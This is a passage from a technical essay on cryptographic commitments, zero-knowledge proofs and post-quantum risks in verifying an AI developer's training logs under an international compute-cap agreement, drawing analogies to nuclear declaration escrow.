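Haines and colleagues recommend post-quantum encryption as a practical measure for elections. It works over ordinary networks, but its secrecy is only computational, so the developer needs its assumption to hold until 2057. *Anthropic's AI quantum findings put future encryption under scrutiny* (Eddy, 2026) reported on 1 December that Anthropic's model Claude had discovered a theoretical quantum attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the standard post-quantum methods for exchanging keys and signing messages. The attack may never become practical, but the developer would be relying on nobody improving it for thirty years. The courier is therefore safer for the few entries that must stay secret longest.

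### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, proposed a simple test for whether an organisation is moving to new cryptography quickly enough. Let x be the number of years its data must stay secret, y the number of years it needs to replace its current system, and z the number of years until someone can break that system. If

x + y > z,

some of the data will become readable too early. The organisation will send its last message under the old system y years from now, and that message must stay secret for x years more.

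The same test works for soundness and binding if x is how long each must last. Suppose the developer trains a new model every January on the same schedule as in the running case, and keeps using the old cryptography for three more years. If the break comes in January 2035, then y = 3 and z = 8.

| Guarantee | x | x + y | Lasts long enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness, until t1 | 2 months | about 3.2 years | Yes |
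| Binding, until t2 | 10 years | 13 years | No |
| Hiding, until t3 | 30 years | 33 years | No |

State B can safely accept the last old-style proof in March 2030, but the log behind it must stay secret until 2060, 25 years after the break. A faster migration would put fewer logs at risk but would not protect those already sent. Even if the developer switched immediately after the January 2027 run, x alone would exceed z for both binding and hiding.

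Nobody knows z. If the chance of a break were 5 percent every year, an assumption would survive two months with a probability of about 99 percent, ten years with 60 percent and thirty years with 21 percent. An assumption can therefore be good enough for soundness but too risky for secrecy. Statistically hiding commitments keep their contents hidden even after a break, but the break could still expose any ciphertexts sent with them.

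### When a break may come

In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015), Mosca estimated a one in seven chance that someone would break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption based on factoring, by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031. No public break had appeared by the start of December 2026, which was the more likely outcome under his estimate. Meanwhile, estimates of the size of the quantum computer needed have fallen sharply.

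Babbush and colleagues calculate that a quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem on a 256-bit elliptic curve with at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million of the most expensive logical operations. A logical qubit is a reliable unit that engineers build from many unreliable physical ones. On hardware similar to today's superconducting chips, the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, almost 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. (They kept the circuits secret and published a zero-knowledge proof of their size.)

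Lower estimates followed in the autumn. The company Alice & Bob estimated that 22,593 of its "cat qubits", whose hardware suppresses one of the two main types of error, could break RSA-2048 in three days, according to Ivezic (2026), in *Alice & Bob*. Thompson (2026), in *Could 30,000 Qubits Put Exposed Bitcoin Keys at Risk?*, reported an estimate that about 30,000 specialised qubits could break an elliptic-curve key in roughly an hour. These totals are not directly comparable because they assume different hardware, and nobody has yet built either kind at this scale. Some estimates also leave out practical problems. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, points out that a well-known estimate of a million qubits for RSA assumes that none of them is defective.

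For harvested records, it hardly matters whether an attack takes minutes or days, because the attacker already has the ciphertext. Babbush and colleagues expect some types of quantum computer to be too slow to steal a Bitcoin payment in transit, though they could still attack keys that have been public for a long time. A slow quantum computer might therefore threaten the developer's secrets several years before a fast one could threaten a short live exchange with fresh parameters.

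Factoring on ordinary computers is improving too, with help from AI. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com reported that it rose to 862 bits in September 2026 and to 896 bits 16 days later, both times with AI coding agents. The agents adapted existing software to run on graphics processors, without a new mathematical method, and 896 bits is still far from 2,048. Still, the records show that old key sizes can fail sooner than past trends suggest, just because engineering now takes less work.

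Governments have begun to set deadlines for moving to post-quantum cryptography. The US National Security Agency wants operators of national security systems to migrate faster, and new acquisitions face a deadline of 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography*. In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to finish migrating by 2035. If a log must stay secret until 2057, even the 2027 deadline is too late for any part an adversary has already copied. A developer starting in January 2027 should not send such a log under RSA or elliptic-curve encryption.

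### Do AI secrets need decades?

This assumes that the developer's secrets will still matter in 2057, which AI developers have some reason to doubt. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a single consumer graphics card match the best models of roughly a year earlier. A rival that decrypts the weights of a 2027 model in 2035 may get a model worse than one it can download for free. If secrecy is needed for only two years, Mosca's sum for the example above is 2 + 3 = 5, which is less than 8, so even the old encryption would be adequate.

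This is a good argument about the commercial value of ordinary model weights, but the log also includes the training data. That data may contain medical records or private messages, and the people concerned may still be alive in 2057. Weights can also reveal training data, so even a model that nobody wants to use any more could expose personal information. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorised a few books almost entirely.

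Military secrets can also outlast the model's commercial value. Armed forces often keep equipment for decades, so an enemy with the weights of an old targeting model could use them to find inputs that fool it. Details of a data centre's security or power supply remain useful to a saboteur as long as the building stands, although its location is probably visible from space.

Training methods are the hardest case. In an open race, competitors rediscover methods, publish them or hire the people who know them, so most methods probably lose their value within a few years. A cap on computation could make them valuable for longer. If nobody may use more than 10^24 FLOP, rivals can no longer catch up by building larger clusters, and a method that gets more out of the same computation becomes one of the main ways to gain an advantage. Revealing such a method could also help someone outside the agreement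 build a dangerous model with little hardware. The evidence that AI secrets expire quickly comes from a market without such a cap, so it is a weak guide to how long methods would stay valuable under the agreement.

Official secrecy periods suggest that thirty years is not excessive. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, sets a general limit of 25 years for classified US records but exempts some information, including any whose release would impair the use of advanced technology in a weapon system or reveal current weaknesses of important installations. Exempt records can usually stay secret for up to 50 years, or up to 75 for a few kinds, such as key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. British departments normally transfer their records to the archives after 20 years. The United States withholds individual census returns for 72 years, and England and Wales withhold them for 100.

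The developer can therefore set different secrecy periods for different parts of the log. Two or three years may be enough for the weights of a commercial model with no sensitive training data, 25 to 50 years for military details, and a human lifetime for personal records. If the developer seals them all under one scheme or sends them over one channel, the longest period applies to everything. The developer could shorten that period considerably by keeping personal records out of the training data.

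## Why one side must rely on an assumption

A developer whose log must stay secret for decades wants statistical hiding. State B wants statistical soundness and binding, because it cannot observe what the developer can break. No exchange of ordinary messages can give both sides what they want. The proof of this for commitments is short and needs no assumptions, but for proof systems the result depends on a widely held belief about computation.

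### Why no commitment can have both guarantees

Damgård and Nielsen give a short argument with two cases. Suppose the developer commits to the bit 0 by sending C = Commit(0; ρ).

1. No random string ρ′ satisfies Commit(1; ρ′) = C. With unlimited computing power, State B can try every ρ′, find that none works and conclude that the bit is 0. The commitment does not hide it.
2. Some ρ′ does satisfy Commit(1; ρ′) = C. With unlimited computing power, the developer can find it by the same search and open C as a 1. The commitment does not bind the developer.

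Allowing small errors does not help. Let p be the probability that a commitment to 0 has no opening as a 1. State B searches for such an opening and guesses 0 if it finds none, and 1 otherwise. If both bits are equally likely, State B is right with probability (1 + p)/2. The developer can open a commitment to 0 as a 1 with probability 1 − p. Statistical hiding therefore requires a negligible p, while statistical binding requires a p close to 1. An intermediate value protects neither side. At p = 1/2, State B reads the bit correctly 75 percent of the time, and the developer can change a 0 to a 1 half of the time.

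The same reasoning covers protocols with many messages, since C can stand for the whole conversation. It applies only if each party sees everything the other sends, so Damgård and Nielsen list noisy channels and groups of several parties as exceptions. Brassard and colleagues describe commitments that withstand unlimited computing power if more than two thirds of the participants are honest (in some cases half is enough) and each pair has a private channel. Several states could hold a commitment to the log in this way, but the developer would then need most of them to stay honest until 2057, which may be harder to believe than a mathematical assumption.

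Adding parties does not remove the need for an assumption if the parties can't talk to each other. *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Pedersen, 1992) considers a dealer who splits a secret into shares so that any k holders can recover it. The holders check their shares without further conversation. If even a dealer with unlimited computing power cannot hand out inconsistent shares, then every share that would pass the k-th holder's check gives the same secret. The other k − 1 holders can search for such a share, combine it with their own and learn the secret without the k-th holder.

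### Pedersen and ElGamal commitments in small numbers

Two standard constructions show the trade-off in numbers small enough to check by hand. Both use the powers of 2 modulo 23, which are

2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1.

After these 11 values the list repeats, so exponents count modulo 11. Let g = 2 and h = 13, which is 2^7. A real system uses a group with perhaps 2^256 elements, where finding which power of g equals h is the discrete logarithm problem. Suppose the developer wants to commit to the number of times its training run crashed, which was 3.

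**Pedersen.** To commit to m, the developer picks a random r from 0 to 10 and computes com = g^m · h^r. (The voting scheme described above uses this formula with other letters.) With m = 3 and r = 5, the commitment is 2^3 × 13^5, which leaves the remainder 9. The same value fits every message:

| Message m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
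| Randomness r that gives 9 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 4 |

Each message has exactly one matching r, and the developer picked r at random, so the value 9 is equally likely whatever the message was. This makes the commitment perfectly hiding. It is binding only as long as the developer does not know the exponent 7, because knowing it would let the developer compute the whole table. Pedersen also proved the converse, that anyone who can open one commitment in two ways can compute the exponent, so breaking the binding is exactly as hard as finding this discrete logarithm. For instance, the openings (3, 5) and (4, 8) give 2^3 × 13^5 = 2^4 × 13^8, so the exponent is (3 − 4)/(8 − 5) modulo 11, which is 7.

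In an ElGamal commitment, the developer sends two values, (g^r, g^m · h^r). With m = 3 and r = 4, these are (16, 6). Only one r from 0 to 10 gives 2^r = 16, so the first value fixes r = 4. Then 2^m = 6/13^4 = 8, which leaves m = 3 as the only message that fits, so the commitment is perfectly binding. But anyone who learns the exponent 7 can raise 16 to the seventh power to get 18, divide 6 by 18 to get 8 = 2^3, and recover m = 3. Hiding therefore depends on the discrete logarithm problem being hard and, strictly, on the hardness of a related problem that may be easier.

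The second value is itself a Pedersen commitment, as NCC Group's *On the Use of Pedersen Commitments for Confidential Payments* points out for a close variant. Here 6 alone would fit every message from 0 to 10, but 16 and 6 together fit only one. In *Switch Commitments*, Ruffing and Malavolta (2017) use ElGamal commitments so that a payment system can start with computational binding, which is more efficient, and switch old commitments to statistical binding if doubts about the assumption arise. This does not avoid the limit, because the pair (16, 6) determines the message from the day the developer sends it, so its hiding is only computational both before and after the switch.

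ElGamal is an example of a general method. *Commitment Schemes* (2008), a set of lecture slides, shows that any secure encryption system gives a perfectly binding commitment, because a ciphertext has only one correct decryption. Whoever sets up the system must delete the secret key, since anyone who keeps it can read every commitment. For ElGamal, the parties can avoid this risk by generating h without ever producing the exponent.

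The two schemes need opposite precautions during set-up. With Pedersen commitments, State B may choose h and keep the exponent secret, which protects it against false openings. The developer only has to check that h belongs to the group and isn't 1, since h = 1 would reduce the commitment to g^m. With ElGamal commitments, the developer may know the exponent but State B must not. If neither trusts the other to choose, Pedersen suggests that they generate g and h together using a coin-flipping protocol.

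### The matching limit for proofs

A similar limit applies to proofs that are both statistically sound and statistically zero-knowledge. Fortnow derived this limit in *The Complexity of Perfect Zero-Knowledge* (1987) by asking what the simulator does when the claim is false. The definition of zero-knowledge does not constrain the simulator in that case.

Fortnow's example is graph isomorphism. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the nodes of one turns it into the other. The prover sends H, a randomly renamed copy of the graph G₁. The verifier picks G₁ or G₂ by coin toss, and the prover shows a renaming that turns the chosen graph into H. If the graphs are not isomorphic, H can match at most one of them, so a cheating prover fails at least half the time. The simulator picks G₁ or G₂ first and then randomly renames its nodes to make H. When the graphs are isomorphic, the simulator's records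 have exactly the same distribution as real ones.

When the graphs are not isomorphic, the simulator still produces records that look convincing, but H is isomorphic only to the graph it came from. A prover can use this difference to show that two graphs are *not* isomorphic. The verifier secretly picks G₁ or G₂, renames its vertices, and sends the result, and the prover must say which graph it came from. If the graphs were isomorphic, even a prover with unlimited computing power could only guess.

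Fortnow generalised this to every kind of claim that has a statistically zero-knowledge proof. If such a claim is false, a powerful prover can show that it is false in a short conversation. So if the claim that a graph has a Hamilton cycle had a statistically zero-knowledge proof, every graph without a Hamilton cycle would have a short interactive proof that it has none. Nobody knows how to give such proofs. Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos had shown in 1987 that their existence would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its second level.

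The polynomial hierarchy sorts questions by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate in them. "Is there a tour that visits every node?" is on the first level. "Is there a move that wins against every reply?" is on the second, and each further exchange of moves raises the level. A collapse to the second level would mean any question with a fixed number of alternations could be rewritten with only two. Most theorists think this is very unlikely.

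The limit does not apply to some claims. According to *On the Round Complexity of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, graph isomorphism and non-isomorphism both have statistically zero-knowledge proofs that require no computational assumption. So does the claim that a number is a square modulo n, which State B has to prove during set-up if it picks the parameters for factoring-based commitments. For every such claim, a powerful prover can use a short conversation to prove it if it is true and disprove it if it is false. The developer's claim that some log passes a long checking program is not known to have this property.

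Nobody has proved that the hierarchy does not collapse. A proof would also settle whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. On 28 November, *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026) described that question as still unsolved. A few days earlier, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI had proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, called VP ≠ VNP. But a researcher quoted in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) said that the original question still needs new methods.

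Beliefs about hard problems can turn out to be wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI systems had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture behind many claims about which problems are too hard to solve quickly (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). Such a disproof would not show that P equals NP. If P did equal NP, the limit on proofs would disappear, but every computational guarantee would also fail, and State B could check any such claim without the developer's help.

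### When the claim is about what the developer knows

If the commitment to the log is statistically hiding, State B must rely on an assumption even when the proof system is statistically sound. The Pedersen commitment 9, for example, has an opening to every number from 0 to 10. The claim "this commitment contains a number below 5" is therefore true of 9, and of every other commitment in the group, whichever number the developer committed to. State B needs proof that the developer *knows* an opening with a number below 5.

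Brassard and Crépeau note that such proofs of knowledge are of interest only if the prover's computing power is limited. For example, a claim to know the factors of a large number would be trivial for a prover with unlimited power, since it could simply compute them. A developer with unlimited power could likewise compute an opening of its commitment to any log it chose, including one for a run that never took place. Choosing statistical hiding for the log therefore means that State B must be the side that relies on an assumption.

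### Which assumptions are enough

State B wants that assumption to be as weak as possible. Brassard and colleagues based their statistically hiding commitments on specific problems such as factoring and discrete logarithms. Later researchers replaced these with more general assumptions, including *collision-resistant* hash functions, for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. Naor and colleagues then needed only a one-way permutation. They left open whether any one-way function would be enough, even one that sends many inputs to the same output.

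In 2006 Nguyen, Ong and Vadhan proved in *Statistical Zero-Knowledge Arguments for NP from Any One-Way Function* that any one-way function is enough to build these arguments. At the time they could not build an ordinary statistically hiding commitment from such a function, so they used a weaker tool. The sender commits to one value and opens it, then commits to another and opens that. Both commitments hide their contents, but only one has to be binding, and a cheating sender can choose which one during the protocol. This is enough for zero-knowledge arguments but not for the training log, which the developer has to open outside the proof. The log needs the ordinary commitments that Haitner and colleagues later built from the same assumption.

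The assumption can hardly be weakened further, because zero-knowledge proofs for any non-trivial class of claims already imply a weak form of one-way function. But the construction by Nguyen and colleagues, which uses this weaker assumption, needs more rounds as the security level rises, while collision-resistant hashing allows a constant number. A designer would normally accept the stronger assumption to get fewer rounds. Neither approach depends on factoring or discrete logarithms, so State B can rely on an assumption that a quantum computer is not known to break, and the developer can still have statistical hiding.

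### Combining assumptions

A side that must rely on an assumption can reduce its risk by using two, and the way to do this depends on which side it is. Running the protocol twice under different assumptions protects State B if the commitments are statistically hiding, but makes the developer's secret less safe if they are only computationally hiding.

Brassard and colleagues solve this by splitting each bit instead of repeating it. To commit to b, the prover picks a random bit b₁ and sets b₂ = b ⊕ b₁, where ⊕ is exclusive-or (0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ). The prover commits to b₁ under one assumption and to b₂ under the other. For example, if b = 1 and b₁ = 0, then b₂ = 1. A snooper who reads only b₂ still doesn't know whether b is 0 or 1, because b₁ was chosen at random. To open the commitment, the prover opens both parts.

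Splitting b is the wrong choice for statistically hiding commitments, because a cheating prover can flip b by changing either part and so has to break only one of the two assumptions.

| | Statistically hiding commitments | Statistically binding commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same bit under both assumptions | A cheat must break both to reopen it | A snooper must break only one to read it |
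| Split the bit by exclusive-or | A cheat must break only one to reopen it | A snooper must break both to read it |

If two assumptions each have a 10 percent chance of failing during the period that matters, and the failures are independent, a combination that fails only when both assumptions fail has a 1 percent chance of failing. A combination that fails when either assumption fails has a 19 percent chance, nearly twice the risk of using a single assumption. But if there is an 8 percent chance that one event, such as the arrival of a quantum computer, breaks both assumptions, even the safer combination has at least an 8 percent chance of failing. The two assumptions should therefore come from different kinds of mathematics and have no known attack in common.

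Mixing the two types of commitment does not avoid the limit either. If the developer commits to the same number with both Pedersen and ElGamal, the pair is perfectly binding, but anyone who breaks the ElGamal half can read the number. If the developer instead splits the number between them, the number is perfectly hidden, but a developer who breaks the Pedersen half can change it.

### A quantum compromise

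Quantum communication alone does not remove the limit on commitments, and theorists have evidence that it doesn't remove the limit on proofs either. But it allows a compromise called *certified-everlasting* zero-knowledge. The proof is statistically sound, but at first it is only computationally zero-knowledge. The verifier then destroys what it received and sends the prover a certificate showing that it has done so. If the certificate passes the prover's test, the proof is statistically zero-knowledge from then on.

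This is impossible with ordinary data, because a verifier can keep a copy of whatever it claims to have deleted. Quantum data cannot in general be copied. A qubit can store a bit in either of two bases, standard or diagonal. Measuring the qubit in the same basis returns the bit, while measuring it in the other returns a random result and erases the bit. A simplified commitment with four qubits works as follows.

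1. **Commit.** The prover stores the bits 1, 0, 0 and 1 in four qubits, using the standard basis for qubits 1 and 3 and the diagonal basis for qubits 2 and 4. It sends the qubits and puts the list of bases in an ordinary, statistically binding commitment. It also sends the secret bit masked by 1 ⊕ 0 = 1, the exclusive-or of the bits in qubits 1 and 3.
2. **Open.** If the verifier is entitled to the secret, the prover reveals the bases. The verifier measures qubits 1 and 3, computes the mask and removes it.
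3. **Delete.** Otherwise, the verifier measures all four qubits in the diagonal basis and reports the results. The prover checks that those for qubits 2 and 4 are 0 and 1.

A verifier that wanted to keep the secret could measure everything in the standard basis, but its results for qubits 2 and 4 would be random and pass the check only a quarter of the time. With 256 qubits, of which the prover tests about half, the chance of passing falls to about 2^−128. After an honest deletion, the bits in qubits 1 and 3 no longer exist, so someone who breaks the commitment to the bases in 2057 learns which qubits held the mask but can't recover the mask itself.

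*Certified Everlasting Zero-Knowledge Proof for QMA* (Hiroka, Morimae and colleagues, 2021) constructed the first proofs of this kind, for a class of claims that includes all of NP. *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Bartusek and Khurana, 2022) then showed how to give certified-everlasting hiding to any statistically binding commitment. The resulting proofs resemble Blum's protocol. The prover sends many commitments, and the verifier names the ones it wants opened and sends deletion certificates for the rest. The prover then opens the ones requested.

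The limit on proofs does not apply because secrecy is not guaranteed to last if the verifier refuses to certify deletion. Hiroka and colleagues suggest that the prover could penalise such a verifier. In the interactive version, the developer can also withhold the openings until it has valid certificates, so State B cannot get a proof without deleting. State B could still keep the unopened commitments and wait for someone to break them.

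In December 2025 Pappu extended the idea to proofs that consist of a single message. The obvious approach, letting a hash function choose which commitments the prover opens, fails because a dishonest verifier could return the unopened commitments, pass the deletion test and keep the opened ones, which are enough to convince anyone. If the verifier could divide the proof this way, the prover could do the same and send only the convincing part. That would be a proof with both statistical guarantees, which the limit makes unlikely.

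Pappu avoids this in two ways. Both rely on *learning with errors*, the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random mistakes, and both assume a public random string that a trusted party has prepared.

- **Returning the proof.** The prover entangles the proof with the qubits, so that the verifier can't separate a convincing part from a part to give back. After checking the proof, which barely disturbs it, the verifier returns the whole quantum state. Both sides need quantum computers that can compute and check ordinary proofs in superposition, that is, for many inputs at once, and a link that carries qubits in both directions.
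- **Sharing entangled pairs.** The prover and verifier start with pairs of entangled qubits, one half of each pair on either side. The prover's message tells the verifier how to measure some of its halves, and the verifier deletes the rest by measuring them in the diagonal basis. The parties only have to measure single qubits, and all their messages are ordinary data. However, somebody has to distribute the pairs, and the verifier has to preserve its halves until the prover's message arrives.

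The second design is much closer to existing technology, since quantum key distribution also measures single qubits. In either design, the verifier can check and delete the proof immediately, so nobody has to store qubits for years.

The developer would gain a lot, because the assumption that hides its secrets in the proof would have to hold only until State B certifies the deletion, perhaps in March 2027, instead of until 2057. State B would gain too, because the soundness of the proof would no longer depend on what the developer could break. But State B would have to give up the proof and keep only a record that it had accepted it. The commitment to the log would not benefit in the same way, because State B needs it until 2037. A quantum version would have to survive in storage for ten years, and its assumption would have to hold for as long.

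Only the prover can check Pappu's certificates, which is also a drawback for rival states. If the developer said State B's certificate was invalid and State B insisted it had deleted everything, a third country could not tell who was right. Pappu expects that publicly checkable certificates are possible with stronger cryptographic tools, but leaves constructing them as an open problem.

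## Commitments that are opened later

State B no longer needs the commitments inside the proof after March 2027, but the developer may have to open entries of the training log until 2037. The developer may also have to prove new claims about the log. In *Proposal*, a draft standard for proofs about committed data, Benarroch, Campanelli and colleagues want commitments to work with any proof system, including ones not yet developed. The last proof about a commitment may therefore come long after the first. Binding must hold from t0 until the last opening or the last proof that refers to the commitment, whichever is later.

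### Reopening a commitment after a break

In the example modulo 23, the developer committed to the 3 crashes in its training run by sending 9, which is 2^3 × 13^5. Suppose the developer learns in 2033 that 13 = 2^7. It can now write its commitment g^m · h^r as a single power of g, with the exponent m + x·r, where x = 7. Any other pair (m′, r′) with the same exponent gives the same commitment, so to open it as m′ the developer needs

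r′ = r + (m − m′)/x,

counting modulo 11. For m′ = 8, the difference 3 − 8 is −5, or 6 modulo 11. Dividing by 7 is the same as multiplying by 8, because 7 × 8 = 56 leaves the remainder 1. This gives 6 × 8 = 48, which leaves 4, so r′ = 5 + 4 = 9. State B checks the opening (8, 9) by computing 2^8 × 13^9, gets 9 and accepts that the run crashed 8 times.

In a real group with 2^256 elements, this arithmetic is just as quick once somebody knows x. The same x works for every commitment made with the same g and h, so computing it once would let the developer rewrite every entry of every log it had sealed with them. Outsiders who can compute discrete logarithms don't need to know the original opening. In the small example, they can work out that 9 = 2^5 and then choose any m′ and r′ for which m′ + 7r′ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by the group's order.

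### What an old proof still shows

Suppose the proof of March 2027 showed that the developer knew an opening of the commitment 9 with a number below 5. That remains true after 2033, but the commitment no longer guarantees that the number the developer reveals is the one it knew in 2027. If the developer opened 9 as 8, State B would see that this contradicts the proof and conclude that the developer had cheated either in 2027 or since. A more careful cheat would claim 0, 1, 2 or 4 crashes, all of which are consistent with the proof.

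After a break, a false log therefore only has to agree with what State B has already checked. The March 2027 proof covers only the total computation, so if State B asks in 2034 whether the run used a stolen dataset, the developer can write a log that stays under 10^24 FLOP and doesn't mention the dataset. State B could limit this by demanding proofs of more claims in 2027, but it would have to guess which questions will matter later.

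Even a perfectly sound proof system would not help either. After the break, the developer can know an opening of the commitment to a log that omits the stolen dataset, so the claim to know one is true and the proof system will accept it.

### Nuclear declarations opened site by site

Arms control researchers had already proposed sealing declarations for years at a time. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) aimed to encourage states to declare their warheads early, which most are reluctant to do. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) then set out a scheme for North Korea. The United States wants a complete list of nuclear sites at the start of negotiations, but North Korea fears that the United States would use the list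 to choose bombing targets if the talks failed. Under the scheme, North Korea would hand over a single hash that commits it to the whole list, then open the list one site at a time as the talks progress.

The hash is the root of a Merkle tree that covers the whole country. A grid with lines one minute of latitude and longitude apart has 151,200 points, each with an entry that either describes a site or states that there is none. Philippe and colleagues expect only 100 to 200 real sites. Each description has two layers, so North Korea can reveal a facility's type and status first, and the number of warheads and the amounts of uranium and plutonium only shortly before an inspection. Each description also contains a random number from North Korea and one from an outside party, and the outside number shows that the commitment is not older than that number.

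If the United States suspects an undeclared site, it names the coordinates and North Korea opens the entry for that point. If the site is in the declaration, both sides wait for its scheduled inspection. If it isn't, North Korea has to accept a special inspection, so leaving a site out is risky. This risk deters omissions only as long as the commitments are binding. A state that could change what an entry opens to could omit a secret site and, once the United States named the coordinates, claim to have declared it from the start. Inspectors can compare an opened entry with what they find at the site, but they can't see what the state originally wrote.

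More recent proposals extend the idea. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) describes a state that limits its silo-based missiles without a treaty partner. The state protects its declaration cryptographically and periodically shows satellites empty silos selected using public random numbers. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose a "Warhead Passport" that combines commitments with zkSNARKs to track warheads without intrusive inspections. Warheads can stay in service for decades, so the passport's commitments would have to stay binding until the last proof about the warhead.

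### Collisions and second preimages

The effect of a break on these schemes depends on the type of commitment. The North Korean escrow uses hashes, and opening a hash commitment in two ways requires two different inputs with the same hash. A cheat who can find such inputs before t0 is free to choose both, so any matching pair, called a *collision*, will do. After t0 the hash is fixed, and the cheat has to find a *second preimage*, which is another input with that same hash.

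Philippe and colleagues report that finding a collision in an n-bit hash by trial and error takes about 2^(n/2) attempts, while finding a second preimage takes about 2^n. For n = 256, these are about 2^128 and 2^256 attempts. Collisions are much easier to find because 2^128 inputs already form about 2^255 pairs, any of which might match.

The old 128-bit hash function MD5 shows how large the gap can be. An ordinary computer can find MD5 collisions in seconds. In November 2007 the cryptographers Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger published the MD5 hash of a document predicting the winner of the 2008 US presidential election. They had prepared twelve documents with that hash, each naming a different winner. But somebody who committed to a prediction with MD5 in 1995, when nobody knew how to find collisions, would still struggle to change it today. Finding an input that matches a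 given MD5 hash takes about 2^123 steps with the attack Yu Sasaki and Kazumaro Aoki published in 2009, compared with 2^128 by trial and error.

For State B, this means that a hash commitment must resist collisions when the developer makes it, but afterwards it only has to resist second preimages. Pedersen commitments have no such fallback, because whoever learns x can open any of them, old or new, to a different value. State B can also make collisions harder to prepare by sending a random number that the developer must put at the start of the data, because the developer can't complete a collision until the number arrives.

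Very long inputs make second preimages easier to find. SHA-256, the most common modern hash function, reads its input in blocks of 64 bytes and updates a 256-bit internal state after each one. A log of one petabyte (about 2^50 bytes) has about 2^44 blocks, so hashing it produces about 2^44 internal states. John Kelsey and Bruce Schneier showed in 2005 that a forger can try to match any of these states instead of the final hash.

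1. The forger writes a false beginning and adds an *expandable message*, a sequence built from collisions that can have many different lengths but always leads to the same internal state. For this log, it costs about 44 × 2^129 computations.
2. The forger tries different next blocks until the internal state matches one of the 2^44 states from the original log. This costs about 2^(256 − 44 + 1) = 2^213 computations.
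3. The forger copies the rest of the original log and adjusts the expandable message so that the total length is unchanged. This is necessary because SHA-256 includes the length in its last step.

The attack is about 2^43 times faster than trial and error, but it still needs about 2^213 hashes, which is infeasible. A billion machines each computing 10^18 hashes per second would take about 10^37 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. The forged log would also contain long stretches of gibberish. If the developer hashes each megabyte separately and combines the results in a Merkle tree, replacing one particular megabyte would take about 2^243 hashes. Even a large quantum computer would need roughly 2^128 steps to find a second preimage, although it could open a Pedersen commitment to a different value in hours or days.

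### Hash commitments that hide statistically

With enough randomness, a hash commitment, like Pedersen's, can hide the log even from an adversary with unlimited computing power. Shai Halevi and Silvio Micali published a construction in 1996 and proved that it does this. *Long-Term Protection of Integrity and Confidentiality* (Geihs, 2018) describes a form of it that works as follows with a 256-bit hash function H.

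1. The developer draws a random string d of 1,024 bits and computes y = H(d).
2. It computes s = H(m), where m is the log.
3. It picks a random function f from a *universal* family, meaning a set of simple functions that spread their inputs evenly, with the condition that f(d) = s.
4. It sends y and f. To open the commitment, it reveals m and d, and State B checks that H(d) = y and f(d) = H(m).

An attacker who knows y and f learns practically nothing about which log the developer used, because every possible hash of the log fits almost the same number of strings d. There are 2^1,024 possible strings but only 2^256 values of y, so about 2^768 strings match any given y. The function f sorts these into 2^256 groups of about 2^512 strings, one group for each possible hash. To open the commitment in two ways, the developer would need either two strings with the same y or two logs with the same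 s, and both are collisions in H.

The developer can use such a commitment for each entry and join them in a Merkle tree. Geihs and Buchmann (2018) prove in *ELSA* that opening some entries of such a tree reveals practically nothing about the others. This design suits both sides better than Pedersen commitments, although proofs about hashed data usually require more computation. If the developer needs more efficient proofs, it can consider commitments based on other mathematics. Cabarcas, Demirel and colleagues (2015), in *An Unconditionally Hiding and Long-Term Binding Post-Quantum Commitment Scheme*, designed commitments that support proofs of knowledge, hide their contents unconditionally and are meant to stay binding against quantum computers.

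### Training logs inspected years later

A training run can last for months, and the developer commits to its log as the run proceeds. In Shavit's design, software built into AI chips occasionally saves a copy of the model's weights, and the developer must later supply a training transcript that accounts for the copies inspectors find. Each entry in such a log has its own t0. The developer can include the hash of the previous entry in each new one, so it cannot insert or remove an entry without changing all the later ones. Philippe and colleagues suggest the same for states that update a declaration periodically. The state signs each new commitment together with a hash of the previous signed one, which ties the new commitment to all the earlier ones.

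An opened training log is harder to check than an opened missile site. By 2034 the developer may have scrapped the chips that trained the model, and the log may be the main evidence left. State B can repeat part of the training. It starts from one saved copy of the weights, applies the logged data in order and checks that the result is close to the next copy. To produce a convincing false segment, the developer therefore has to carry out some real training. But if the developer can replace individual entries after committing to them, it can wait until State B picks a segment and then fabricate only that one. It has less freedom to do this if State B already holds copies of the weights from before and after the segment.

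The developer also has to keep the log and the random strings until 2037. If firms stored sensitive data for only a few days, as Baker and colleagues suggest they might, there would be nothing left to open later. A developer with something to hide could also lose the random strings on purpose, because it cannot open any commitment without them. The agreement should therefore treat a failure to open as a violation, or at least as grounds for a wider inspection.

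### Renewing a commitment before it breaks

If the developer has already used a commitment whose binding may fail before 2037, the two sides can still protect the log, but they must apply most of the remedies before the binding fails.

| Remedy | Deadline | What State B relies on afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Renew the commitment | Before the old binding fails | The new commitment scheme |
| Renew the timestamps | Before anyone can forge the old ones | The new timestamp scheme |
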